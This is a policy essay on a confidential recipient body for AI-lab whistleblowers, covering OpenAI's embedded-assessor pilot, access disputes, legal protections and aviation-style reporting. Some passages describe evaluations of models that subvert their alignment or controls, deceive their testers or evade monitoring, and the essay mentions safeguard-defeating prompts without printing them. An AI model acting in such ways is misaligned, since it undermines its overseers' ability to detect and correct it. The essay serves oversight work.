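- Balesni said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". According to the letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them.
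- Wang said she had accidentally opened an executive's email, which she could still see because of a company IT error, and had reported it within minutes.

OpenAI says the researchers broke its procedures for handling information, while the researchers say they stayed within their mandates. These claims are partly about different things, so both could be true. For example, a researcher might have been supposed to talk to METR but used the wrong channel or shared a document without clearance. One side's account could also be wrong.

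OpenAI did not say publicly which information the researchers had mishandled, which rule each had broken, or whether it was accusing all three of the same thing. Without those details, outsiders can't tell whether this was an ordinary security case or a punishment for being too open with evaluators. Koch and his co-authors see it as punishment. They write that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly fired people for allegedly doing so. Their argument depends heavily on what the researchers say the company told them.

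In a similar earlier case, OpenAI fired another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, in April 2024 over an alleged leak. According to Free Press Journal, he said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

The effect on other staff is much the same whoever is right. The three researchers said they feared that OpenAI's communication about their dismissals had chilled its culture of open disagreement about safety. They are not neutral, but the fear is reasonable. Employees who work with outside evaluators know that one of the company's main contacts for those evaluators lost his job, but they don't know what he did wrong. Even a very strict published rule would probably deter fewer people from speaking, because staff could tell when they were following it. A recipient body would need each developer to state in advance, in writing, what its staff may tell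 the body and how.

### METR's report on Anthropic

On 5 November METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, using internal data that Anthropic had let it access. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. In a separate review, METR said Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. An evaluator who could only test the models from outside would have struggled to make that correction.

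METR is also fairly independent financially. It takes no payment for its risk assessments, although companies give it access and free use of their models, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*.

Readers of the report can't check most of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said this evidence could help other developers speed up. That is a plausible safety reason, but Anthropic would want to keep the same details from its competitors anyway.

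The redactions did less damage than they might have because METR told readers how important the missing evidence was. A redacted passage may hide a trivial number or the main basis for a conclusion, and usually only the company and the assessor know which. Here, readers know they are relying largely on METR's judgement and can decide how far to trust it.

William Saunders wanted an independent organisation to be able to make this sort of statement. METR's report suggests that people will listen to such statements. According to NPR, the report raised concern in the field about how close the top companies are to having AI build more powerful AI by itself, and some people are calling for new regulation. But METR had a company's permission to look at the data and publish its conclusions, while a recipient body acting on an insider's report might not have permission to do either.

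### The terms of OpenAI's pilot

On 16 November OpenAI announced that it had chosen its first four embedded assessors, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has a different task:

- Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or controls. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four things to examine: whether training encourages subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses its models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.
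- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It can set its own priorities within that run. It has also preliminarily agreed to assess OpenAI's monitoring.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests, to see how well they catch deception and similar behaviour.
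- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, will help monitor and debug training runs. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

The assessors will work on site in a secure environment. Depending on what each evaluation needs, they will have some of the same resources as OpenAI's researchers, including source code, training data and saved versions of models from different points in training. OpenAI's protocols also cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which usually mean a wait before someone can move between an overseer and the company it oversees.

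This is much more than a hotline or an ethics committee would see. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilot because OpenAI ran it voluntarily and the assessors are credible, though he thinks Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work. He also argues that the pilot falls short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI presented it as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord and did not mention the pledge, which was much stronger.

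Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. From early December, Transluce staff can use a handful of models, including at least one OpenAI has not released, and read their raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. OpenAI pays for the computing but not for Transluce's work. It also approves each member of the embedded team and can screen them for security problems and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce says the arrangement is not comparable to "employee-level" access.

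If Transluce and OpenAI disagree, Transluce goes first to its contact at OpenAI and then to the company's executives and the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also bypass management by approaching the committee directly, but the committee is still part of OpenAI's organisation.

OpenAI also sees Transluce's report before the public does, and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. A trial sponsor gets no such preview of a committee's closed report. Some early access is hard to avoid when the report contains the company's own secrets, but it means that an insider whose information ended up in a draft would have to assume the company would read it.

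A second restriction, which may matter more, is that Transluce can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI says the first assessments focus on models during training and internal use, so the public might not hear about some of the most relevant findings. The Safety and Security Committee will get the unredacted findings, so a bad result would at least reach people with some authority over the company.

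Apollo Research's agreement lets OpenAI ask for redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain publicly how redactions affected its conclusions and what it was unable to assess. It calls these "meta-transparency" rights and regards them as essential. Transluce has a similar right and will list the access requests that OpenAI declined. It will also record its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum.

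### Who may talk to the assessors?

Under Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, OpenAI approves certain employees in advance to talk to the assessors. If any other employee approaches an assessor, Apollo has to bring OpenAI in before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to talk to employees who are not yet on the approved list.

Suppose the tester who is worried that a model could help with bioweapons works at OpenAI and is not on the list. An Apollo researcher might be better able to judge the danger than anyone at the Attorney General's office. But the tester couldn't explain the concern to that researcher without OpenAI first learning that they wanted to talk. A tester who didn't mind OpenAI knowing that could have used its internal reporting channel.

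Apollo also can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it in an *attestation* or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

This rule is reasonable because employees can be mistaken about work outside their own team, and it is easier to hold the company to a formal statement than to a casual remark. The right to report a refusal also discourages the company from refusing too often. But a request for attestation would be dangerous for an insider with a concern, because it would tell OpenAI what somebody had said. If only a few approved employees knew about the subject, the company could probably identify who had spoken.

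Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none has access to the company's internal Slack messages. She said employees are important because they "help you find your blind spots". An assessor who examines only what the agreement specifies is likely to miss problems its drafters didn't think of.

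Korbak was harsher, writing that embedded auditing would work only if auditors got real employee-level access and calling Altman's September statement "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. There is some support for that expectation, since Transluce says it and OpenAI have agreed that they intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment and deeper access in early 2027. The details are not final.

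### The dispute over Apollo's access

Less than three weeks after the announcement, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, publicly complained that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". Apollo had already said the pilot's terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

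*OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called Meinke's statement a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". He was disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence the decision during their talks. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, told Axios that the company had "walked the walk" on safety, which doesn't answer the complaint about scope.

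Chen was talking about initial access and Meinke about the full scope, so they may disagree mainly about what would come later. In its announcement, OpenAI had promised Apollo "selected public and unreleased models and training checkpoints" for the first stage, along with training data, monitoring records and conversations with researchers. If Meinke has described the offer correctly, it covers one part of one model's training, which sounds like much less. Nightingale wrote in a memo that the access offered was not enough to assess the claims Apollo was supposed to examine. As of 5 December the talks were continuing.

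A charter like the ones trial committees use would normally have settled access in advance. Apollo and OpenAI instead announced their pilot first and were still arguing about access in December. Nobody has run many embedded assessments, and a rigid agreement might have prevented Apollo from following up on something unexpected. But flexibility can also reduce access when the company makes the decisions.

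The dispute shows the value of Apollo's right to discuss its limits. Without that right, Apollo might have had to choose between quitting and publishing a report whose readers would not know how little it had seen. But in the reply, Chen treats a public complaint as pressure in a negotiation, so an assessor that wants more access next month might hesitate to complain again.

According to Faisal, OpenAI has resisted publicly led oversight by arguing that the US government lacks the expertise and capacity to evaluate frontier models, and that the industry can keep itself safe by hosting groups like Apollo. This argument is much weaker if those groups can't see enough to reach a conclusion.

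### Access by invitation

Embedded assessors can check a claim against the company's own records, which a recipient body would find very hard to do. If an insider reports that a monitoring system misses dangerous behaviour, someone who can sample the system's records could quickly find out whether the insider has misunderstood.

A company invites its assessors, chooses what they see and, in Apollo's case, hears about unplanned conversations before they properly begin. An insider's concern may fall outside the agreed scope or be about the people who set it. An independent body would have to accept concerns from any insider, on any dangerous subject, without the company's knowledge. The terms that Apollo and Transluce have described don't give employees that freedom.

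A recipient body that heard a worrying report could still ask an embedded assessor to look at the relevant records. Under the present terms, this could expose the insider. The assessor might have to ask OpenAI for something outside the assessor's scope, and a sudden request for one team's monitoring data would make people wonder who had suggested it. An assessor with broad, routine access could check the same data without asking anyone. Insiders therefore have a reason to care about employee-like access for assessors, even if they never speak to one.

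A developer could go further and let its staff take concerns to the embedded assessors in confidence. It would have to drop the rule about employees who are not on the list and promise not to punish anyone for using the channel. Even then, some insiders would reasonably hesitate, because an assessor who passed on a damaging concern might not be invited back. Transluce, for example, still has to settle the details of its 2027 access with the company it is assessing.

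## How should the body receive secrets and protect those who bring them?

A recipient body first needs a legal basis for receiving a developer's secrets, because it would receive them without the developer's knowledge. Embedded assessors see such secrets because the developer gives them access.

### The federal immunity for trade secrets

In the United States, passing on a trade secret can lead to a lawsuit and sometimes to criminal charges. Congress made an exception in the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. Under *Exceptions to prohibitions*, a section of the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* title, a person is not liable under federal or state trade-secret law for revealing a secret in confidence to a government official or an attorney "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law".

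The immunity also covers contractors and consultants. People who suspect a violation keep it even if they turn out to be wrong. Employers must mention it in any agreement that governs confidential information. But it doesn't excuse someone who got the secret by unlawfully opening files.

In the earlier example, the tester's company lawfully released a model that helps people make bioweapons. If the tester gives a private panel the details, the immunity probably won't apply, both because the panel's members are not officials (and mostly not attorneys) and because nobody suspects a violation. Telling a state official instead would solve only the first problem. But if the release broke the safety framework that the company published under California's SB 53, the tester could suspect a violation, and the immunity should cover a confidential report to the Attorney General.

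The statute allows a person to reach an official "directly or indirectly", so a private body that forwarded every report to an official might argue that it was only a go-between. That argument would be risky to rely on, and it wouldn't help with reports of dangers that break no law.

The immunity also applies only to trade-secret law, so a developer could still try to sue for breach of a confidentiality agreement. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) quotes an AI employee from an anonymous survey who believed that using a government channel would have breached such an agreement. The employee may have been wrong about the law, but that belief would still deter people from using the channel.

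Wilson and colleagues want Congress to extend the immunity to information about significant risks to public welfare. They also point out that an insider may not need to reveal a trade secret. The finding that a model is dangerous might not be a secret, even if the company's method of testing the model is. The body should therefore ask for the finding first, and for the method only if it can't judge the finding without it.

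### Four legal forms

A *public agency* fits the existing immunity best, since its staff are government officials. The public may be able to request its records, although NASA, which runs a confidential reporting system for aviation, withholds identities under exemptions for personal privacy and internal deliberation. The bigger problem may be distrust, since an insider worried about a military contract might not want to tell the government that signed it.

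A *statutory private body* would be a nonprofit that a law names as a permitted recipient. Legislators could tailor the immunity for disclosures to it, so that it covers dangers that break no law and overrides confidentiality agreements. There is some precedent for making companies share secrets for safety. Wilson and colleagues cite a federal rule on highly hazardous chemicals that requires employers to make trade secrets available for incident investigations and compliance audits, though employers may ask for confidentiality agreements. But such a body would need a new law, and Congress has not yet passed even the basic AI whistleblower bill.

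A *law firm* can start work immediately. Psst, the nonprofit that supports technology whistleblowers, already works much like one. In January 2025 it opened an encrypted online "safe" where insiders can leave information for its lawyers, according to TIME. Insiders can ask for help at once, or ask the lawyers to do nothing until someone else reports something similar. Attorney-client privilege protects the deposits and generally keeps such communications out of court. People who want Psst's lawyers to contact them must confirm that they intend to seek legal advice.

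Attorney-client privilege suits a recipient body poorly because it protects people seeking legal advice, while the tester mainly wants experts to judge a danger. A lawyer must also put the client's interests first. If the client gets frightened and withdraws, the lawyer generally has to stay silent, however dangerous the model is. The federal immunity covers disclosures to attorneys, but it still requires a suspected violation.

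The remaining form is a *recipient that companies accept by contract*. Each developer would promise not to sue or punish anyone who took a concern to the body. This would mostly remove the trade-secret problem, because the owner of the secrets would have consented. In a similar arrangement, NASA also receives confidential reports of close calls from American railway staff, under agreements between the railway regulator and individual rail companies. According to NASA's *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 filing on both systems, these agreements can protect reporters from discipline by their employer as well as from fines.

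A contract protects only people at developers that sign it, and a developer could refuse to renew it after an embarrassing case. A developer also can't waive confidentiality for secrets that belong to someone else, such as a chip supplier.

| Legal form | Could insiders safely describe a lawful danger? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public agency | Only where another law, such as SB 53, protects the report | Insiders may not trust the government |
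| Statutory private body | Yes, if legislators include lawful dangers | It needs a new law |
| Law firm | Partly, through privilege | The client's interests come first |
| Recipient accepted by contract | Yes, at companies that have signed | Companies can refuse or withdraw |

Starting with the contract seems best, because in September 2026 the leading developers were competing to promise outsiders access. Insiders at developers that refuse to sign would still need a statute to protect them, and they may need the body most.

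### NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System

On 1 December 1974 an airliner approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood an air traffic clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines, as NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts.

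The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, started a reporting programme in 1975. After six months it had received no reports, according to AOPA, an aircraft owners' and pilots' association. The airline pilots' union told the FAA that it could not be the one to receive reports because it also punished pilots. NASA took over as a neutral third party in April 1976, and about 400 reports a month came in from the start, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*.

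The change of recipient may not fully explain the rise from none to 400 reports a month. An FAA official was also pushing for very strong promises of immunity at the time, so pilots got better protection along with a new recipient.

A pilot who has flown at the wrong altitude, for example, reports it to NASA on a form with a strip at the top for a name and contact details. Two analysts screen each report within five working days. They combine reports about the same event and may telephone the pilot to clarify something. NASA then stamps the strip and returns it as a receipt, without keeping a copy. Analysts remove anything else that could identify the people involved, and NASA eventually destroys the original report. NASA has no power to fix hazards itself, but if one looks serious, it alerts whoever can fix it.

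The FAA promises not to ask NASA for reports that could identify anyone, and a federal regulation bars it from using the reports in enforcement. In the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), it also offers a limited immunity. If it learns of a violation some other way, it may still record the violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend their licence if four conditions hold:

- the violation was inadvertent;
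- it did not involve a crime, an accident or evidence that the pilot is unqualified;
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation in the previous five years;
- the pilot can prove that they sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when they should have known about it.

Confidentiality has exceptions. NASA forwards reports of crimes to the Justice Department and reports of accidents to the accident investigators. It also sends both to the FAA, with the names left in. NASA tells people not to send it such reports, which is fairer than letting them discover the exception afterwards.

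By April 2026 the system had taken in more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts, about one for every 280 reports. Some of the resulting fixes are small. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X on the pavement so that pilots would not mistake the area for an active taxiway. NASA also says the reports contributed considerably to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which restricts nonessential cockpit activity during critical phases of flight.

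NASA is describing its own programme, and it concedes that nobody can count the accidents the programme has prevented. The programme's record of keeping reports confidential is stronger evidence for a recipient body. According to the FAA, as of 2021 NASA had run the programme for 45 years without a breach of confidentiality.

### Where the aviation model stops working

Even with names removed from reports, a frontier developer's staff would be much easier to identify than airline pilots. A report of a missed altitude could come from any of thousands of crews, but few people work on any one unreleased model.

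Immunity like the FAA's would also not help AI insiders, who would fear their employer more than any regulator. Pilots mostly report their own mistakes, which the regulator can promise not to punish, but AI insiders would often be reporting deliberate decisions by their managers. The railway agreements are closer to what insiders need.

Most of the confidential aviation reports NASA receives now come through employers. In its 2025 filing, NASA expected about 126,000 aviation reports a year, including 107,100 that airlines would forward from their own reporting programmes. AI developers might eventually collect and forward minor concerns routinely in the same way, but this would not help someone who is afraid of the company.

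NASA doesn't verify the aviation safety reports it receives, according to its *ASRS Database Online*, so it can discard the reporters' identities. But a body that may have to accuse a developer will want to ask its sources further questions, perhaps months later.

The aviation system's cost is a poor guide for the same reason. NASA spends about $3 million a year processing aviation reports, or roughly $24 each. The railway system costs about as much but receives only 4,000 reports a year, or $750 each. A body receiving AI concerns would probably get far fewer reports, and a single one could occupy several specialists for weeks.

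### Anonymous or confidential?

The recipient of an *anonymous* report doesn't know who sent it, while the recipient of a *confidential* report knows but promises not to tell. Reports to NASA's system start out confidential and become nearly anonymous once NASA returns the identifying strip to the reporter.

Anonymity protects the sender even if the recipient is careless, dishonest or under a court order. But the recipient can't easily tell an insider from a prankster or a competitor, or two independent witnesses from one person writing twice. If the developer later fires the sender, the body may be unable to confirm that they had reported anything. A two-way inbox like the EU AI Office's at least lets the recipient ask questions.

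Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab (ASML) has worked with Psst on how to prove that an anonymous sender works at the company. In one method, the sender receives a unique code disguised as a grocery list and emails it from their work account. Mail servers attach a cryptographic signature to outgoing messages, so the body can confirm that the email came from the company. The employer's system keeps a copy of the email, but the copy shows only a grocery list. Another method uses the verified work address on the sender's LinkedIn account without collecting their name.

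The lab has also built a prototype that encrypts each report, splits it into fragments and stores them on separate servers. The servers release the fragments only when enough matching reports about the same company and issue have arrived. This helps people who hold back because they fear being the first to report. Wilson and colleagues describe Boeing employees who had each seen safety hazards but didn't know about one another, and so could not present the whole story.

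For grave AI risks, though, waiting for a match could be a mistake. If only one person saw a failed test, their report could stay locked until after the model is released. The body should offer matching to insiders who want it, but warn them that a match may never come.

Confidential reporting gives the body more information, but someone could then steal or leak the insider's name, or demand it in court. Most serious concerns will probably need confidential reporting eventually, because the body can't responsibly accuse a developer on the word of someone it can't question properly. Insiders should be able to start anonymously and give their name later, once they trust the body.

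### How a story identifies its source

Removing a source's name does little to protect them if the details of their report identify them. Suppose a developer has 4,000 staff. Sixty have access to a project, and six of those attended a meeting where managers decided to release a model despite a failed safety test. One of the six reports this to the body, which writes to the company.

If the letter only expresses concern about safety testing, any of the 4,000 people could be the source. Naming the project narrows the suspects to 60, and describing the meeting narrows them to six.

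The company would suspect some of the six people in the room more than others. Suppose the source has complained before, and the company thinks them three times as likely to have talked as any of the others. It would then put the chance that the source talked at three in eight. If two of the others are the managers who made the decision, the company will rule them out, which leaves four people and raises the chance to one in two.

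Someone can also identify a source by combining details from separate inquiries. Suppose that a month later the body asks about a document that 15 people have opened, two of whom were at the meeting. Anyone who compares that question with the first letter can narrow the 15 suspects to those two.

The colleagues who said nothing are in danger as well, since a company that guesses wrong will punish one of them.

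Editing helps when the identifying detail isn't essential to the secret. The body can leave out the meeting and write that "staff on the project" knew about the failed test, so the source could be any of 60 people. But sometimes the meeting itself is the secret, and no wording can hide that only six people were there. The body could then wait until more people know, or look for the same fact in records that someone else can lawfully see. If neither works, the source has to decide whether to accept the risk of being identified.

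The charter could bar the body from passing information to a developer if fewer than, say, 20 people could have known it, unless the source agrees. Any such number is arbitrary, and the body will often have to estimate how many people knew. But even a rough count would make the body think before it writes to the developer.

### An intake procedure

A recipient body could use one intake officer much as a clinical trial uses an independent statistician, except that the officer would keep the source's name from the body's own reviewers. The officer should be a lawyer, because the federal immunity covers attorneys. The procedure might run as follows:

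1. The insider describes the concern in general terms. Before hearing any secrets, the officer explains what the law or the developer's contract protects, and when the body would have to reveal a name.
2. The officer confirms that the insider works or has worked at the company.
3. The officer takes a full account and asks, for each important fact, who else knew it.
4. The officer writes an edited file, and the insider checks it for anything that would give them away.
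5. The reviewers study the file and send any questions back through the officer.
6. Before the body contacts the developer, the officer counts how many people could have been the source, including what earlier letters have given away.

The insider's check in step 4 matters because an outsider can't know that only one team uses a certain nickname for a model. The officer should also paraphrase company documents instead of quoting them. A company that suspects a leak can give each employee a slightly different version of a memo, and a single quoted sentence may then reveal the source.

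Some details are dangerous in themselves. The tester may have the exact wording that defeats the model's safeguards, along with the model's answers about pathogens. A reviewer who knows the biology could read these on a computer with no network connection and write down only a conclusion, such as how much time the answers would save a trained biologist. The body would keep the conclusion but no copy of the answers. Nobody could recheck the reviewer's reading later, so two specialists should read the material separately and record their conclusions before discussing them.

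The tester must also have a lawful way to show the material, since they could lose their legal protection by taking files without permission. A contract with the developer could provide one. Without such a contract, the tester may have to describe the answers from memory, which is weaker evidence.

The intake officer is the weak point of this procedure. The reviewers see only what the officer writes, so a careless or biased summary could hide a serious concern from them, and an officer who is bribed or threatened could reveal every name. NASA has two analysts screen each report, and a recipient body should have a second officer who can compare the edited file with the original account. One more person would then know the name, but the extra check is probably worth that risk.

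### Spies, subpoenas and old files

A body that heard from insiders at every frontier developer could hold a better collection of AI secrets than any single developer. Foreign intelligence services and competitors would want it. A small nonprofit can't expect to keep out a determined government, so its best protection is to hold little that is worth stealing.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses whistleblower programmes as one way for states to check that others are following AI rules. These programmes would be non-public and narrow in scope, and a central aim of the overall scheme is to protect models, data and code from theft. A recipient body could similarly refuse to accept source code, training data or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), since it would rarely need these to judge a concern.

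Courts pose a different threat because the body can't simply refuse their demands. A developer that sues a former employee over a leak might use a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, to get the body's records. Psst already faces this risk because a lawyer holds a key to its safe, and TIME notes that an opponent could sue to obtain the key. Legal privilege should defeat most such attempts, but only if the opponent respects the law.

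NASA solves this by not keeping names, so it has none to hand over. A recipient body could partly copy this method by deleting the insider's name once the officer has confirmed who they are. The insider could then return through an anonymous inbox with a random code. The officer would still remember some names and might have to testify, which is another reason to use a lawyer.

The body needs to keep the edited files longer than the names, because two vague reports a year apart may make sense only together. Five years might be reasonable, with a review before any deletion. The body must set the period in advance, since it could be guilty of destroying evidence if it started shredding files after a subpoena arrived.

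Deleting names could hurt insiders who later need to prove they made a report. NASA's stamped strip avoids this problem because only the pilot keeps the proof. The body could give each insider a signed receipt with a date and file number but no description of the concern. If the developer fired an insider for reporting a suspected violation of law, the Defend Trade Secrets Act would let the insider use the secret in a lawsuit over the firing, as long as they filed it under seal.

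### Would insiders use it?

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines what encouraged and deterred past whistleblowers. Beri and Baker drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a US nonprofit. The cases span 1978 to 2020 and 15 industries. For each case, they spent 90 minutes to three hours reading interviews, news reports and academic work, and filled in 58 fields about the person, the wrongdoing and what happened afterwards. They gave a range where the sources were unclear.

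At least 87% of the whistleblowers seemed to have a moral motive, and 27% a financial one. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation, and at least four people received death threats. Half made their first report inside the organisation, but at least 83% made their last one outside it. At least 40% had doubted that anyone would act on what they said.

Only four of the 30 whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied sought anonymity. All four got it at first, but two later lost it. Beri and Baker still recommend anonymous reporting, and they are probably right, but the recommendation isn't based on these cases. They drew the sample from lists of famous people, and someone who stays anonymous is less likely to become famous. They also suspect that severe stress kept some whistleblowers from thinking clearly about protecting themselves.

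The sample has other limits, which Beri and Baker acknowledge. It contains only people whose reports succeeded, so it can't show what separates them from people who failed or kept quiet. It is also small, and even if the 30 had been a fair sample of all whistleblowers, four in 30 would be consistent with a true share of about 4% to 31%. Finally, 43% of the cases involved government bodies, where the pressures may be quite different from those at an AI company.

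Beri and Baker favour paying whistleblowers a share of the penalty, as the SEC does, and perhaps a larger share in AI because whistleblowers there risk such lucrative careers. Few of the 30 whistleblowers they studied had a financial motive, but this is weak evidence against paying because few could have claimed a reward. A body that receives concerns, however, would have no penalties to share, especially when the danger breaks no law. It could pay an insider's legal costs instead. It should avoid paying for reports, because a developer would use the payments to discredit every warning.

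Their advice on staffing relies more on the SEC's experience than on the 30 cases. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 fiscal year, and critics estimate that 30 to 50 people sift them, or roughly 500 to 830 tips each. Psst's first year suggests that a new and little-known service would receive a more manageable number. Its co-founder told GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, that Psst had received roughly 100 requests for support, including submissions from 55 employees through a test version of the safe.

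Beri and Baker also want an advice service for people who aren't sure whether what they have seen counts as a violation. In one study they cite, half of 26 pharmaceutical whistleblowers reported stress-related health problems such as panic attacks and insomnia. That is a good reason for a recipient body to let insiders talk to the intake officer before they commit to anything, and to have someone other than the reviewers check on them afterwards.

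## How should the body tell a grave concern from a mistaken one?

The body would hear only from people who chose to speak, whereas a data monitoring committee sees the results for every patient in a randomised comparison. An engineer might report that a monitoring system missed three dangerous actions without knowing that it had caught thousands of others, or that another team had fixed the fault a week earlier. Colleagues who saw the same thing and thought it harmless would have no reason to contact the body, and some who found it alarming would be too frightened to do so.

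This self-selection can bias the evidence in either direction. A company with many pessimistic staff may look more dangerous than it is, while one that punishes dissent may look safer than it is. Trials also have gaps in their data, such as the late reports in the arrhythmia trial, but the staff there had a list of clinics to search, which a recipient body would not have.

### How much is a warning worth?

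Suppose the body receives 100 concerns, of which three are grave and true. The rest are honest mistakes, minor problems and perhaps a few fabrications. The reviewers are good at their job and flag 90% of the grave concerns and only 10% of the others. These figures are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grave and true | 2.7 | 0.3 | 3 |
| Everything else | 9.7 | 87.3 | 97 |
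| Total | 12.4 | 87.6 | 100 |

Only 2.7 of the 12.4 flagged concerns are grave, or about 22%. The reviewers judge each kind of concern correctly 90% of the time, but most of their flags are false alarms because harmless concerns far outnumber grave ones.

A second independent report can greatly raise the odds that a flagged concern is grave. Before any review, those odds are 3 to 97. Reviewers flag 90% of grave concerns and 10% of others, so a flag multiplies the odds by nine, to 27 to 97, or a probability of about 22%. If another insider independently reports the same problem and the reviewers flag that report too, the odds rise to 243 to 97, or about 71%. A third independent report, also flagged, would raise the probability to 96%.

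If the second insider only repeats what the first one told them, the figure stays at 22%, because the reviewers would flag the copy whenever they had flagged the original, whether or not the danger was real. The body often won't know whether the second report is independent or a copy. If there is an even chance that it is a copy, the figure rises only to about 32%.

Two people can also make the same mistake without having spoken to each other. If both relied on a dashboard that showed the wrong numbers, their reports would agree and both would be wrong. The body therefore has to ask how each person came to believe what they reported, as well as whether they have talked.

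The results also depend heavily on how many concerns are grave to begin with:

| Grave concerns per 100 | Chance after one flagged report | Chance after two independent flagged reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 45% |
| 3 | 22% | 71% |
| 10 | 50% | 90% |

Concerns that the reviewers don't flag are mostly safe to set aside, since only about one in 290 would be grave. But for every 1,000 concerns the body receives, it would still reject about three grave ones. It should therefore keep the rejected files and reopen a file when a similar report arrives.

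### What is known about the quality of reports

Nobody knows what share of AI insiders' concerns would be grave, and other reporting systems offer little help in estimating it. The US Office of Special Counsel, which receives disclosures of wrongdoing from federal employees, referred only 27 of 2,535 disclosures for investigation in the 2025 fiscal year, or about 1.1%, according to a law firm's analysis cited in POGO's *Congress Must Protect Whistleblowers After a Year of Attacks*. POGO, a government watchdog group, presents this as a failure of oversight by the office, but the referral rate alone isn't enough to tell whether the office was unwilling to act or most of the disclosures were weak.

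A count of reports can be misleading. The SEC received about 27,000 tips in the 2025 fiscal year, but two people sent about 12,000 of them, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). The same two people had sent more than 14,000 of the previous year's 24,980 tips. Without theirs, that year's total falls to about 11,000, so the workload estimate of 500 to 830 tips per reviewer was probably far too high. Tips from everyone else rose by roughly a third in 2025, while the total rose by only about 8%.

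Awards don't give an accuracy rate either. The SEC made 48 awards in 2025 and 65 in 2026, with the 2026 awards worth more than $158 million (Smoak, 2026, *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*). But it pays only for tips that lead to large penalties, so many accurate tips earn nothing.

The largest study of report quality, Stubben and Welch's *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), analysed nearly two million reports to the internal hotlines of more than 1,000 publicly traded American firms. About 55% were about personnel matters such as harassment and discrimination, and 8% were about workplace safety. Firms that received more reports later had fewer government fines and serious lawsuits, and paid less over them.

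An earlier version of the study, Stubben and Welch's *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), indicates the size of this effect. It compares firms whose hotline use differed by one standard deviation, a typical gap between firms. Over the next three years, the heavier users had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% lower settlements.

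This pattern would be surprising if most reports were noise, but it doesn't prove that the reports prevented the lawsuits. Stubben and Welch also found that firms with weak corporate governance used their hotlines less, and badly run firms probably get sued more anyway. They controlled for related differences between firms but couldn't assign hotlines at random. The safest conclusion is that a developer whose staff raise many concerns is not necessarily more dangerous than one whose staff raise few, so a recipient body should be very reluctant to rank companies by the number of reports it gets.

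Secondhand reports, from people who only heard about a problem, may be more credible than they seem. *Are Secondhand Internal Whistleblowing Reports Credible?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019) found that managers were 47.7% more likely to substantiate secondhand reports than firsthand ones. In it, Stubben and Welch suggest that people rarely pass on petty complaints that aren't their own, while people with firsthand knowledge of a problem may stay silent because they were involved in it.

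"Substantiated" here means that management accepted the report, not that it was true. In *Not just hearsay and rumor*, Stubben, Burris and colleagues (2024) ran experiments to explain the result and found that managers suspect self-interest when people report their own experiences. Some of the gap may therefore reflect managers' distrust of firsthand reports. The body should still listen to the engineer who heard about the bioweapon tests over lunch, but it shouldn't count that engineer and the tester as two independent witnesses.

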